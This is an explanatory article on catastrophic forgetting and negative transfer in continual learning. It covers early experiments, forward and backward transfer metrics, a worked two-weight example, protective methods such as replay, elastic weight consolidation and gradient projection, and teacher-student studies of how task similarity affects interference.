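# Negative transfer in continual learning: why a single network forgets or interferes when it learns related tasks in sequence

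## Learning one task after another in a single network

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the data from earlier ones. It is useful when, for example, a factory adds a product line, a robot needs another skill, or a language model has to cover a new subject. Training a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, on a new task tends to destroy its performance on earlier ones. Earlier training can also make the new task harder to learn than it would be for an untrained network. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note that companies often avoid these problems by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all their data, even though this takes a lot of computing.

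A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The next layer does the same to the results, using other weights. The internal features these layers produce are called the representation, and the last layer, known as the head or readout, turns them into an answer. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are useless.

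Gradient descent is the usual way to improve them. The network answers some examples, a loss function scores how wrong the answers are, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Every weight then takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

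With a slope of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. A training run consists of many thousands of such steps, each on a few examples.

In a monolithic network, all tasks share the same weights, so training on any task changes them. Engineers could instead reserve a separate set of weights, called a module, for each task, but sharing keeps the network the same size however many tasks arrive and lets later tasks use features learned on earlier ones. In the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) attributed forgetting to this sharing, because the same weights that let a network generalise also leave its old knowledge easy to overwrite. The update rule contains only the loss on the current examples. Once the data for task 2 replace those for task 1, no term in the rule keeps the weights near the values that task 1 needs, so a step that lowers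 the error on task 2 can interfere with task 1 by raising its error.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers expected some forgetting, but in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested a standard network on school arithmetic. They trained it on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone and kept checking the ones. By French's account, the share of correct ones answers fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network gave no correct answers.

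McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to repeat an experiment on people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance), and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once they had mastered the second. The network's recall of the first list collapsed before it produced any correct answers from the second. McCloskey and Cohen called the interference "catastrophic" because of this contrast, and the word is now used for forgetting that is abrupt and nearly complete.

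Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached the same result with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output. He used them to model human recognition memory, training them on items one after another and then testing what they had retained. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from unseen ones also fell, or rose and then fell, whereas people's improves. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with some memory learned in advance and one with an added context signal, but none solved either problem.

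Early studies used a strict test that counted an item as forgotten if any output unit was more than 0.5 away from its target. French describes a gentler measure, the time the network needs to relearn the old material, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus. By that measure, some networks that failed every item had kept much of what they learned, since a little retraining brought the answers back. Later work found cases where relearning was not quick, so a score of zero on the strict test doesn't show how much a network has kept. Forgetting also depends on the subject matter, and McRae and Hetherington showed that in highly regular domains, pretraining a network on a random sample of the domain eliminated catastrophic interference from later items.

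McCloskey and Cohen's network was large enough to hold both word lists. It learned them without difficulty when trained on them together, and adding hidden units (the units between input and output) did not prevent forgetting when it learned them one after the other. Van de Ven and colleagues likewise explain that a network that loses task 1 while training on task 2 can learn both if the training alternates between examples of each. Weights that work for both tasks therefore exist, but nothing in training on task 2 alone steers the network toward them.

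In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) built 20 tasks from one collection of handwritten digit images by rotating the images by a different fixed angle for each task. One network trained on the mixed data from all 20 tasks (joint training) reached an average accuracy of 89% after five passes through the data. The same architecture trained on the tasks in order, with no protection for the old ones (sequential fine-tuning), ended at 43%. Twenty separate networks, each with a twentieth of the hidden units, reached 67%. The order of the data alone determined whether the shared network did well above or well below the separate ones.

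French found a hint of the same effect in animals. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and they were no quicker at the last switch than at the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

### The accuracy table

Average accuracy after the last task doesn't show why a network did badly. Van de Ven and colleagues give an extreme example in which a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% and then 0%, though the former forgot the first task and the latter failed to learn the second. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the network on every task after training on each one, and writing R(i,j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks, this gives a T × T table. Row i contains the accuracies on all tasks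 after training on task i, column j tracks the accuracy on task j over the course of training, and the diagonal entry R(j,j) is the accuracy on task j just after the network has learned it.

Backward transfer, the effect of later learning on an earlier task, compares the bottom of a column with its diagonal entry:

backward transfer on task j = R(T,j) − R(j,j)

Researchers usually average this over all tasks except the last. A negative value indicates forgetting. Positive values, which mean that later tasks have improved an earlier skill, are rare in practice.

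In published results on rotated digits, sequential fine-tuning with one pass through each task's data ended at 53% accuracy, with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, it ended at 43%, with −40 points. Adding the losses back gives the average accuracy just after learning each task, which was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. The longer training improved initial accuracy on each task, but the forgetting that followed erased the whole gain and left final accuracy 10 points lower.

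In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) prefer to measure forgetting from the network's best accuracy on a task before the final stage, because accuracy can improve before it declines. In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks. Forgetting is 0.2 measured from the diagonal (the accuracy right after learning task 1) and 0.3 measured from the peak. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the final test when finding the peak, so its forgetting score can never be negative, and a task that ends at its best accuracy scores zero.

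Forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on learning a new one, needs a reference from outside the table. Take a freshly initialised network of the same kind, train it on task j alone, and call its accuracy S(j). This is training from scratch, and

forward transfer on task j = R(j,j) − S(j)

Two invented cases show how the signs can combine. Task A comes first, task B second, and all figures are percentages correct.

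| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on that task alone | 90 | 80 |
| Case 1, after training on A | 90 | 55 |
| Case 1, after training on B | 70 | 86 |
| Case 2, after training on A | 90 | 55 |
| Case 2, after training on B | 65 | 74 |

In case 1, forward transfer is 86 − 80 = +6 points, so having learned A helped with B. Backward transfer is 70 − 90 = −20 points, so learning B sharply reduced performance on A. In case 2, forward transfer is 74 − 80 = −6 points and backward transfer is 65 − 90 = −25 points, so each task hurt performance on the other.

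Adding the two formulas gives a useful identity:

R(T,j) − S(j) = forward transfer on j + backward transfer on j

The left side is the final gap between the shared network and a separate network for task j, so the shared network does better on a task only if it gains more from forward transfer than it loses while learning later tasks. In Case 1, forward transfer is positive, but the shared network still averages only 78% over the two tasks at the end, while two separate networks of the same size would average 85%. A frozen module's weights never change again, so its backward transfer is exactly zero and the final gap equals its forward transfer.

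Published papers measure forward transfer in different ways. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on a task just before training it on that task, and subtract the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. *CORA* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and reward, makes a similar "zero-shot" comparison with a random agent, partly because this avoids the computation needed for separate single-task runs. This kind of score measures what carries over before any practice on the new task, and it can disagree with a comparison against a network trained from scratch. In both invented cases the network scores 55% on task B before any training on it. If B is a two-way choice where guessing gives 50%, zero-shot transfer is +5 points in both cases, even though the earlier task ends up hurting in case 2.

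Other papers also use a trained reference but make different comparisons. *Kaizen* (2023) uses the accuracy of a model trained only on the task in question, as above. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, measures the area between two learning curves, so the score reflects learning speed as well as final skill. If a fresh network succeeds 50% of the time on average over its training run and one already trained on earlier tasks succeeds 60% of the time, the score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Two networks with the same final success rate can therefore score differently if one reached it sooner. Chaudhry and colleagues use joint training as the reference and call the shortfall "intransigence", an inability to learn the new task. Joint training is a harder standard whenever the extra data help, so a network can match S(j) and still count as intransigent.

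The phrase "negative transfer" has several meanings. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, point out that in continual learning it covers both old knowledge that obstructs a new task and new learning that erases an old one. In multi-task learning, where a network trains on several tasks at once, it means that the tasks harm each other. In work on pretrained models, it usually means that something in the pretraining hurts the task at hand. A claim of negative transfer is hard to use unless the direction of the harm is clear.

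### Three comparison learners

Many continual learning experiments include training from scratch, sequential fine-tuning and joint training because each serves a different purpose. Training a separate network from scratch for each task involves no forgetting and no reuse, so it provides the baseline for forward transfer. It is also the simplest modular system. If a network trained on earlier tasks does worse on a new task than one trained from scratch, the earlier training did harm. That harm need not come from a conflict between two particular tasks, because long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a general decline in the ability to learn anything new. Sequential fine-tuning shows how much damage a protective method could prevent. Joint training shows how well the shared architecture can perform when task order is not a problem, but it requires keeping all the old data and training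 on them again.

Joint training is a strong reference but not an upper limit on accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some examples from each earlier task and alters any weight update that would raise the error on them. On the rotated digits it reached 86% after one pass, compared with 83% for joint training. Conflicting tasks can also interfere with each other during joint training.

### Whether the learner is told the task

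The same sequence of tasks can be easy or very hard depending on what the network receives at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three scenarios and illustrate them with the ten handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each.

In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task it is doing. For example, if the first task is to tell zeros from ones, the network only has to choose between those two digits when it is shown an image from that task. Similarly, a person who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument they are playing. Forgetting is trivial to avoid in this setting, because one can keep a separate network for each task. The challenge is to do better than separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common.

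In domain-incremental learning, the form of the problem stays the same but the inputs change, and the network is not told which domain an input comes from. In the digit example, the network always has to decide whether a digit is even or odd. A real-world example is learning to drive in sun and then in snow.

In class-incremental learning, a network must choose among all the classes it has seen so far, such as all ten digits by the end of a sequence of digit tasks. A network that has learned to tell pianos from guitars, and later saxophones from violins, must also tell guitars from violins, although it never trained on the two together. Chaudhry and colleagues argue for testing this way because a task label gives the network part of the answer. If each task contained a single class, the label alone would identify the class.

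Whether the task identity is given at test time matters a lot for separate networks, because without it something has to choose which network to use, and inferring the task is often the hardest part of class-incremental learning. In the rotated-digit experiment, the 20 separate networks reached 67% with the correct network picked for each test image. The single network did not receive the task identity, and a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks very much like a 9, so some of its lower accuracy may be due to missing information as well as overwritten weights.

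## Two tasks on shared weights, worked out by hand

Two tasks can harm each other even in a model with only two weights. For an input x = (x₁, x₂), the model predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss on an example with target y is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)². The gradient of that loss is the error times the input, (w·x − y)x, so training on one example can only move the weights parallel to its input.

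The weights start at w = (0, 0), and task A is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 1. The untrained model predicts 0 and has a loss of 0.5. Training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0 because x₂ is zero, so it ends at w = (1, 0) with a loss of zero.

Task B is also a single example, and it comes in three versions. The *matching* version, with input (1, 1) and target 1, shows pure forward transfer. The weights from A already predict 1, so B needs no training, whereas a fresh model would start with a loss of 0.5.

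The *compatible* version keeps the input (1, 1) but has target −1. The weights from A still predict 1, so the error is 2 and the loss is 2, four times that of a fresh model. Training lowers both weights equally until they reach (0, −1), where they sum to −1. B's loss is now zero, but A's prediction has dropped from 1 to 0 and its loss is back at 0.5, its value before any training. Yet the weights (1, −2) solve both tasks. Since x₂ is 1 in B and 0 in A, it works like a task label, and changing w₂ alone would have fit B without affecting A.

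In the *contradictory* version, B has the same input as A, (1, 0), but its target is −1. B again starts at a loss of 2. Training on B moves w₁ from 1 to −1, which raises A's loss to 2, higher than before any training. No weights can give both 1 and −1 for the same input.

| Version of task B | Input and target | B's loss before training on B (fresh model: 0.5) | Weights after B | A's loss after B | Weights that solve both |
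|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | (1, 1), 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Compatible | (1, 1), −1 | 2 | (0, −1) | 0.5 | (1, −2) |
| Contradictory | (1, 0), −1 | 2 | (−1, 0) | 2 | none |

Learning A first only slows down learning B here. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fresh model needs 21 steps to bring its error on the compatible task below 0.01, and a model that has already learned A needs 24. Both errors eventually go to zero, so only a forward transfer score based on learning speed would show the harm.

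Separate modules would end with zero loss on A and B in all three versions, but would use four weights instead of two. In the matching case the extra pair is unnecessary, and B's module has to learn from scratch what A's weights already do. In the compatible case separate modules avoid both the delay and the forgetting, though a single pair of weights could in principle solve both tasks. The contradictory case requires separate weights, and the model still has to be told which pair to use because the input is the same for both tasks.

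Training on the compatible task misses (1, −2) because gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution nearest its starting point. From (1, 0), the point (0, −1) is about 1.4 away and (1, −2) is 2 away. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied this procedure with any number of weights and tasks. They proved that, even when one set of weights solves every task, some sequences make the model forget nearly everything it learned earlier. Repeating the tasks helps. If the two-weight model returns to A and then to the compatible B, it ends at (0.5, −1.5) and A's loss is 0.125, a quarter of what it was after the first round. Further rounds bring the weights ever closer to (1, −2).

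### When two examples help or hurt each other

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer and interference by the dot product of the loss gradients on two examples, g_A and g_B. To first order, a step of size η against g_B changes the loss on A by −η g_A·g_B. A small step on either example therefore lowers the loss on the other if the dot product is positive (transfer) and raises it if the dot product is negative (interference).

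For the two-weight model the dot product splits into three factors:

g_A·g_B = (error on A) × (error on B) × (x_A·x_B)

The two tasks affect each other only if their inputs overlap, and the signs of the errors determine whether the effect helps or hurts. At the starting point (0, 0), the product is +1 for the matching task and −1 for both the compatible and the contradictory tasks.

The dot product is the same in either order, so forgetting and harm to a new task come from the same conflict. Training on A raised the loss on the compatible B from 0.5 to 2 before any training on B, and training on B then raised the loss on A. Riemer and colleagues conclude from this symmetry that protecting old tasks by reducing how much the examples share weights also makes old learning less likely to help later tasks.

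The rule describes a single moment and can fail at the switch between tasks. Once the model has learned A perfectly, its error on A is zero, so A's gradient is zero and so is its dot product with the gradient of any version of B. The first step on the compatible task (learning rate 0.1) moves the weights to (0.8, −0.2) and raises A's loss to only 0.02. But now the model has an error on A again, the dot product is −0.32, and each further step raises A's loss further. To find the total increase, one has to look at the whole change in the weights.

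### The cost of a whole update

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for that cost. It assumes squared loss, an old task that the model has learned perfectly, and fixed features, meaning that only a linear head is trained on top of a representation that never changes. If learning B moves the head's weights by Δ, then

forgetting on A = ½ΔᵀΣΔ

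Σ is the average, over A's inputs, of the feature vector times its transpose. It shows which feature directions A uses and how strongly. For task A above, Σ has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the formula reduces to half the square of the change in w₁. The compatible task moves the weights by (−1, −1), which raises A's loss by ½ × 1 = 0.5. The contradictory task moves them by (−2, 0), which raises it by ½ × 4 = 2. Both values match the table.

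An update leaves A's loss unchanged exactly when it lies entirely in directions that A's inputs never use. Forgetting is therefore avoidable if some solution to B can be reached from A's weights through those directions, as the move (0, −2) does for the compatible task. It is unavoidable when the two tasks need different values along the same direction, as in the contradictory case. The best compromise for shared weights there is w₁ = 0, which gives a loss of 0.5 on each task. The total loss of 1 is half that of sequential training, but w₁ = 0 is also where the untrained model began.

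Störk concludes, more strongly, that forgetting can be removed only if the tasks use orthogonal directions. The compatible task is a counterexample, because its input (1, 1) overlaps with A's and the weights (1, −2) still solve both tasks. The weaker condition, which Störk proves earlier in the paper, holds.

When a conflict is unavoidable, protecting A only shifts the loss to B. In one of Störk's simulations, unprotected training on B raised A's loss by 13.94. Restricting the updates to directions that A did not use kept A's loss at practically zero but left B with a loss of 13.94. Similarly, holding w₁ fixed in the two-weight model keeps performance on A perfect, but the loss on the contradictory B stays at 2 however long the model trains.

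### From fixed features to deep networks

In a deep network the features change during training, so Σ goes out of date. Störk measured how well the fixed-feature formula predicted forgetting in networks trained end to end. The correlation between predicted and measured forgetting was about 0.93 to 0.95 for shallow networks and moderate step sizes, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for deeper networks.

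Replacing Σ with the curvature of A's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, restores a perfect correlation because the corrected formula is an exact restatement of the change in loss. (The curvature is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope changes in each direction.) Using the formula requires the final weights and A's loss at several points along that line, so it can explain forgetting afterward but cannot predict it. Forgetting can also be calculated without the weights. If the network had learned A perfectly, forgetting under squared loss is half the average squared change in its outputs on A's inputs.

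Curvature also helps explain why deep networks forget so badly. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the direction a new task moves the weights with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply. Those sharply curved directions are rare, so a random move would almost always miss them. In their experiments, nearly 10% of the update fell on the most sharply curved 0.06% of directions, causing about a thousand times more forgetting than a random move of the same length. The first-order approximation captured little of the damage and sometimes predicted an improvement.

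The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the weights learned on the old task. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond to only a few directions, and the old task's steep directions and the new task's gradients both depend on those matrices. They prove this only for networks without nonlinearities. In their analysis the effect is minimal in a network with a single layer of weights, so the two-weight model understates the problem.

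### Protections for a single network

**Replay** mixes old examples into the training on a new task. In the version that Riemer and colleagues use, a small memory holds a random sample of everything seen so far, chosen so that each past example has the same chance of being in it. Each step trains on the current example together with some drawn from the memory:

loss = loss on the new example + loss on the remembered examples

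When the second task is compatible with A, replaying A's one example is enough to bring the two-weight model to (1, −2). If the tasks contradict each other, replay with equal weighting brings the model to the compromise at zero.

Replay can also work with examples that the model generates itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small language model with 2 million weights learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition on three-digit inputs, one after another. Mixing in self-generated examples eliminated the forgetting. But replay reduces the new task's influence on the weights. According to *Forget Forgetting* (2025), a large memory sharply reduces forgetting but weakens the learning signal from the new task, and the network reuses old features where it should learn new ones.

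**Elastic weight consolidation** needs no old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty that works like a spring on each weight, pulling it back to its value after task A:

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Σᵢ is a sum over the weights, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much task A counts. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of A's loss, so the penalty is strong for weights that matter to A and weak for the rest. For the two-weight model F is (1, 0), so the penalty holds w₁ and leaves w₂ free, and training on the compatible task ends at (1, −2).

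The stiffness has to differ between weights. With the same spring on both (F = 1 for each, λ = 2), training on the compatible task stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the model has partly forgotten A and only half learned B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this on handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled differently for each task. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task well, while the weighted penalty reduced forgetting and still let it learn. On sets of ten Atari video games, where 10 points meant human level on every game, an agent without the weighted penalty never scored above 1 point in total, while an agent with it learned to play several games.

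The method hurts performance on a new task when the tasks conflict. On the contradictory task with λ = 9, the model settles at w₁ = 0.8, with a loss of 0.02 on A and 1.62 on B, whereas a fresh model would reach zero on B. The method can also block harmless changes, because it scores each weight separately. If A's input had been (1, 1), both weights would get the same strong penalty for moving, although raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not affect A.

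**Gradient projection** protects directions instead of individual weights. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) introduced a form of it that makes each new step orthogonal to the gradients of the network's predictions on old data. The method in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) relies on the fact that a layer's gradient is always a combination of the inputs to that layer. After each task it stores a matrix U whose columns span the main directions of those inputs, and for later tasks it removes that part of every gradient g:

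g′ = g − UUᵀg

With U = (1, 0), the first gradient on the compatible task changes from (2, 2) to (0, 2), and training goes straight to (1, −2). Training is slow because only one of the two weights can move. At a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 51 steps to bring the error below 0.01, compared with 24 for unprotected training and 21 for a fresh model. On the contradictory task, the projected gradient is zero, so the model learns nothing.

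The method also uses up the directions available for learning. After A and the compatible B, the two-weight model has none left, so it could not learn a third task that conflicted with them. Störk's simulations show the same limit in larger models. If each task occupies r of d directions, losses appear once there are more than d/r tasks.

In the *PACE* (2026) experiments on VocalSet, an audio benchmark, gradient projection cut forgetting over the early sessions from 57.9 to 23.7 points but lowered average best accuracy from 92.1% to 88.2%. Accuracy drops most on new tasks that resemble old ones, because their gradients lie mostly in the protected directions. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) therefore allows updates that are not perpendicular to those directions, and *TRGP* (2022) selects the most closely related old tasks and lets the new task reuse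 their frozen weights, rescaled. In a deep network, projection also doesn't fully protect the old tasks. Peng and colleagues find that it removes only the part of the harmful alignment that arises in the forward pass. Their extension, which also protects directions on the output side of each layer, reduced forgetting by a further 8.1% and raised final performance by 5.9%.

In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) compared how training methods affect the learning of future tasks. After each task in a sequence, they gave the network ten examples of tasks it had not yet reached and measured its accuracy on them. Networks protected by elastic weight consolidation did well on a sequence of five digit tasks, but on sequences of 20 image tasks they got steadily worse at learning new ones after the first few. Networks trained with replay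 or without protection got slightly better as the sequence went on. The unprotected networks also recovered most of their lost accuracy on old tasks after five examples, a much larger gain than five examples gave them on unseen tasks, which means the weights still held much of the old skill.

### The protections on rotated digits

Störk compared the methods on a version of the rotated-digit problem, with ten digit classes at five rotations, learned one after another. The features came from an untrained random layer, so the forgetting formula holds exactly. Störk's own gated method applies gradient projection only against old tasks whose feature directions differ enough from the new task's, and lets similar tasks share. The figures are averages over five runs.

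| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 72.7 | 4.5 |
| Gradient projection | 68.4 | −0.7 |
| Gated projection | 77.1 | 0.2 |
| Replay, 10 examples per class | 79.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate head for each rotation | 90.3 | none |

Gradient projection eliminated forgetting, but its final accuracy was lower than with no protection. Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy suggests that the unprotected model scored about 84% on each rotation just after learning it, while the projected model scored about 68%. Projection had therefore moved the harm from the old tasks to the new ones. Most of this harm was avoidable, because when Störk solved the five rotations separately and combined the solutions using each task's Σ, the shared head reached 88.5%, close to the accuracy of the five separate heads.

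This is a small test. The digits come from a collection of 1,797 images, the network has one trained layer, and Störk chose the gate's similarity threshold from a range that had worked well. On three larger image benchmarks, with a linear head on a frozen pretrained network, the gate tied with plain projection on two and beat it by 0.7 points on the third. Unprotected training was more accurate than plain projection on all three, by 1.2 to 2.3 points. It lost at most 1.4 points to forgetting, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

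### When remembering makes the next task harder

In the two-weight model, the harm from A to the contradictory B disappears after enough training if A is unprotected, but protecting A makes the harm permanent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *AFEC* that, in continual learning generally, if old knowledge interferes with a new task, remembering it precisely makes the interference worse. They take the idea of active forgetting from fruit flies, which grow extra connections while learning something new and then prune back to the earlier number.

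Their method first trains a temporary copy of the weights on the new task, with no penalty for departing from the old weights. It then trains the main network using elastic weight consolidation plus a second penalty, which pulls each weight toward its value in the temporary copy in proportion to its importance to the new task. The copy is in effect a separate module for that task, but the method discards it afterward, so the network doesn't grow.

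On the contradictory task, adding the new springs has the same effect as weakening the old ones. With λ = 9 for the old task and a strength of 4 for the new springs, w₁ ends at about 0.29, the same value that ordinary elastic weight consolidation reaches with λ = 1.8. The new springs could only have an advantage in nonlinear networks, where the path of training affects the result.

In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, a network had to place the ten classes of a photo collection at set positions around a circle, and each task rearranged the positions. With one common image network, average accuracy over two tasks was 46.5% without protection, 82.0% with elastic weight consolidation and 86.1% with AFEC. Stronger protection of the old task raised accuracy on the first task and lowered it on the second. The researchers then froze the features and trained only a new head on a rotated copy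 of the first arrangement. All four architectures did worse on this after elastic weight consolidation than after no protection, so protecting the first task had left features that were less useful for a closely related one.

On 20 image-classification tasks built from dissimilar groups of classes, elastic weight consolidation averaged 51.7% accuracy and AFEC averaged 55.2%. Backward transfer was about the same for both, so AFEC's gain came from learning the new tasks better.

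The largest harm to new tasks appeared when networks learned eight Atari games in a row. In three game orders, networks starting from random weights earned 2.16, 1.44 and 1.68 times the reward of networks carried over from earlier games. The carried-over networks used no method to preserve the old games, so such methods did not cause this harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best strategies for different games conflict, though loss of plasticity could also explain the results. AFEC improved learning of each new game by 28% to 51% over elastic weight consolidation. Wang and colleagues do not compare AFEC with networks started from random weights, so a fresh network for each game might still have learned it better.

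## Networks trained on artificial tasks: which related tasks interfere most

The two-weight model had only three versions of task B. The teacher-student method lets researchers set the similarity of two tasks to any value, so they can measure how the harm changes as the tasks become gradually more alike. A "teacher" is a network whose fixed weights the researcher knows. Its outputs for random inputs serve as the correct answers for a second network, the "student". A second teacher supplies the second task. The researcher can make the two teachers identical, unrelated or anything in between, and can give the student enough units to learn both tasks, so a lack of capacity cannot explain any forgetting. For simple networks with very many inputs, researchers can also use equations to predict the average course of training and check the predictions with simulations.

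### Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, used teachers with one hidden unit each and a student with two. They measured the similarity V of the two tasks as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' incoming weight vectors, which is 0 if the vectors are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. When the teacher changes, the student keeps its hidden units but gets a new head, and the old head stays fixed. Any forgetting must therefore come from changes in the hidden units.

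The student trained on the first teacher for a million steps and then switched to the second. With identical teachers, its error on the first task rose quickly but soon levelled off at a fairly low value. With teachers at right angles, the error did not change at first and then rose modestly. Forgetting was worst when the angle between the teachers was between these two extremes.

Performance on the new task also suffered, but only later in training. Right after the switch, students learned faster the more similar the teachers were. Then all of them got stuck at the same kind of plateau, and only those with nearly unrelated teachers escaped it and learned the second task well. A student that started on the second teacher from random weights did not have this problem. So a related first task sped up learning at first but left the student worse off than training from scratch.

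Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already found that image networks forget most when the tasks are moderately similar. They trained a network on a two-class task from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then on a blend of that task and a different one, mixing both images and labels in set proportions. The network forgot the first task most when the blend was intermediate.

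### Reusing a trained unit or recruiting an idle one

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) follows the student's two hidden units through the switch between tasks to explain the peak. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

During the first task, one student unit aligns with the teacher's unit while the other stays almost inactive. When the task switches, the best strategy would be to leave the trained unit unchanged and learn the new task with the idle one, which would prevent forgetting however similar the tasks are. But gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the current error fastest, even if they belong to the trained unit.

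If the teachers are at right angles, the trained unit doesn't help with the new task, so it moves slightly and returns while the idle unit lines up with the second teacher. If the teachers are identical, the trained unit already fits the new task, so it ends up about where it began and the idle unit stays idle. At intermediate similarity, the trained unit is partly useful, so gradient descent turns it toward the second teacher and uses the idle unit to fit what remains. The old head still reads from the trained unit, which has turned away from the first teacher, so performance on the first task drops.

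Forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity because two trends oppose each other. Just after the switch to the second task, the unit trained on the first moves faster the more similar the tasks are. But the more similar they are, the less damage full reuse of that unit would do to the first task. Unrelated tasks cause little forgetting because the unit barely moves, and identical tasks cause little because reusing it is harmless.

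As a check on real images, Lee and colleagues trained a small network to tell two kinds of clothing apart and then trained it on a blended second task. They switched off one hidden unit at a time and measured how much the error rose. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, and performance on the second task generally depended more on those same units when the tasks were more similar.

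The same picture explains some odd effects of the protective methods. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation pushes the student to use the idle unit. With a strong enough penalty, learning hardly depends on similarity, except when the teachers are identical, because the student is in effect learning each new task with a fresh unit. Replay works much better than elastic weight consolidation when the tasks are identical or unrelated, but worse over a range of intermediate similarity. In that range, discarding the trained weights and training on both tasks from a random start gave better performance on both the old task and the new one.

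### Similar features with different readouts

Two tasks can be similar in the features they use or in their readouts. Classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as low (4 or less) or high (5 or more) can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles requires different features but can use the same readout.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates the two in a linear model with a single output layer that all tasks share. Each example starts from a few hidden variables. One matrix determines how they appear in the input, and another determines which answer they call for. Feature similarity, a, is the correlation between the two tasks' input matrices, and readout similarity, b, is the correlation between their answer matrices. If an untrained network has an error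 of 1, Hiratani's results amount to

error on task 2 before training on it = 1 − 2ab + a²

error on task 1 after training on task 2 = a² × (1 − 2ab + a²)

After the network trains on task 2, its error on task 1 is a² times the error it had on task 2 before that training. Training on task 2 corrects that initial error, and a² is the share of the correction that also affects task 1.

| Feature similarity a | Readout similarity b | Error on task 2 before training on it | Error on task 1 after task 2 |
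|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the features are similar and the readouts differ, the new inputs strongly activate what the network learned before, and the network gives large, wrong answers. Correcting them takes large weight changes in the directions the old task uses. When the features differ, the new inputs hardly activate the old weights, so the network starts task 2 about as badly as an untrained one, and learning it barely affects task 1. The contradictory task in the two-weight model is the extreme case of similar features and different readouts, with a = 1 and b = −1. The formulas then give an error of 4 on both tasks, and the measured losses were also four times those of an untrained model.

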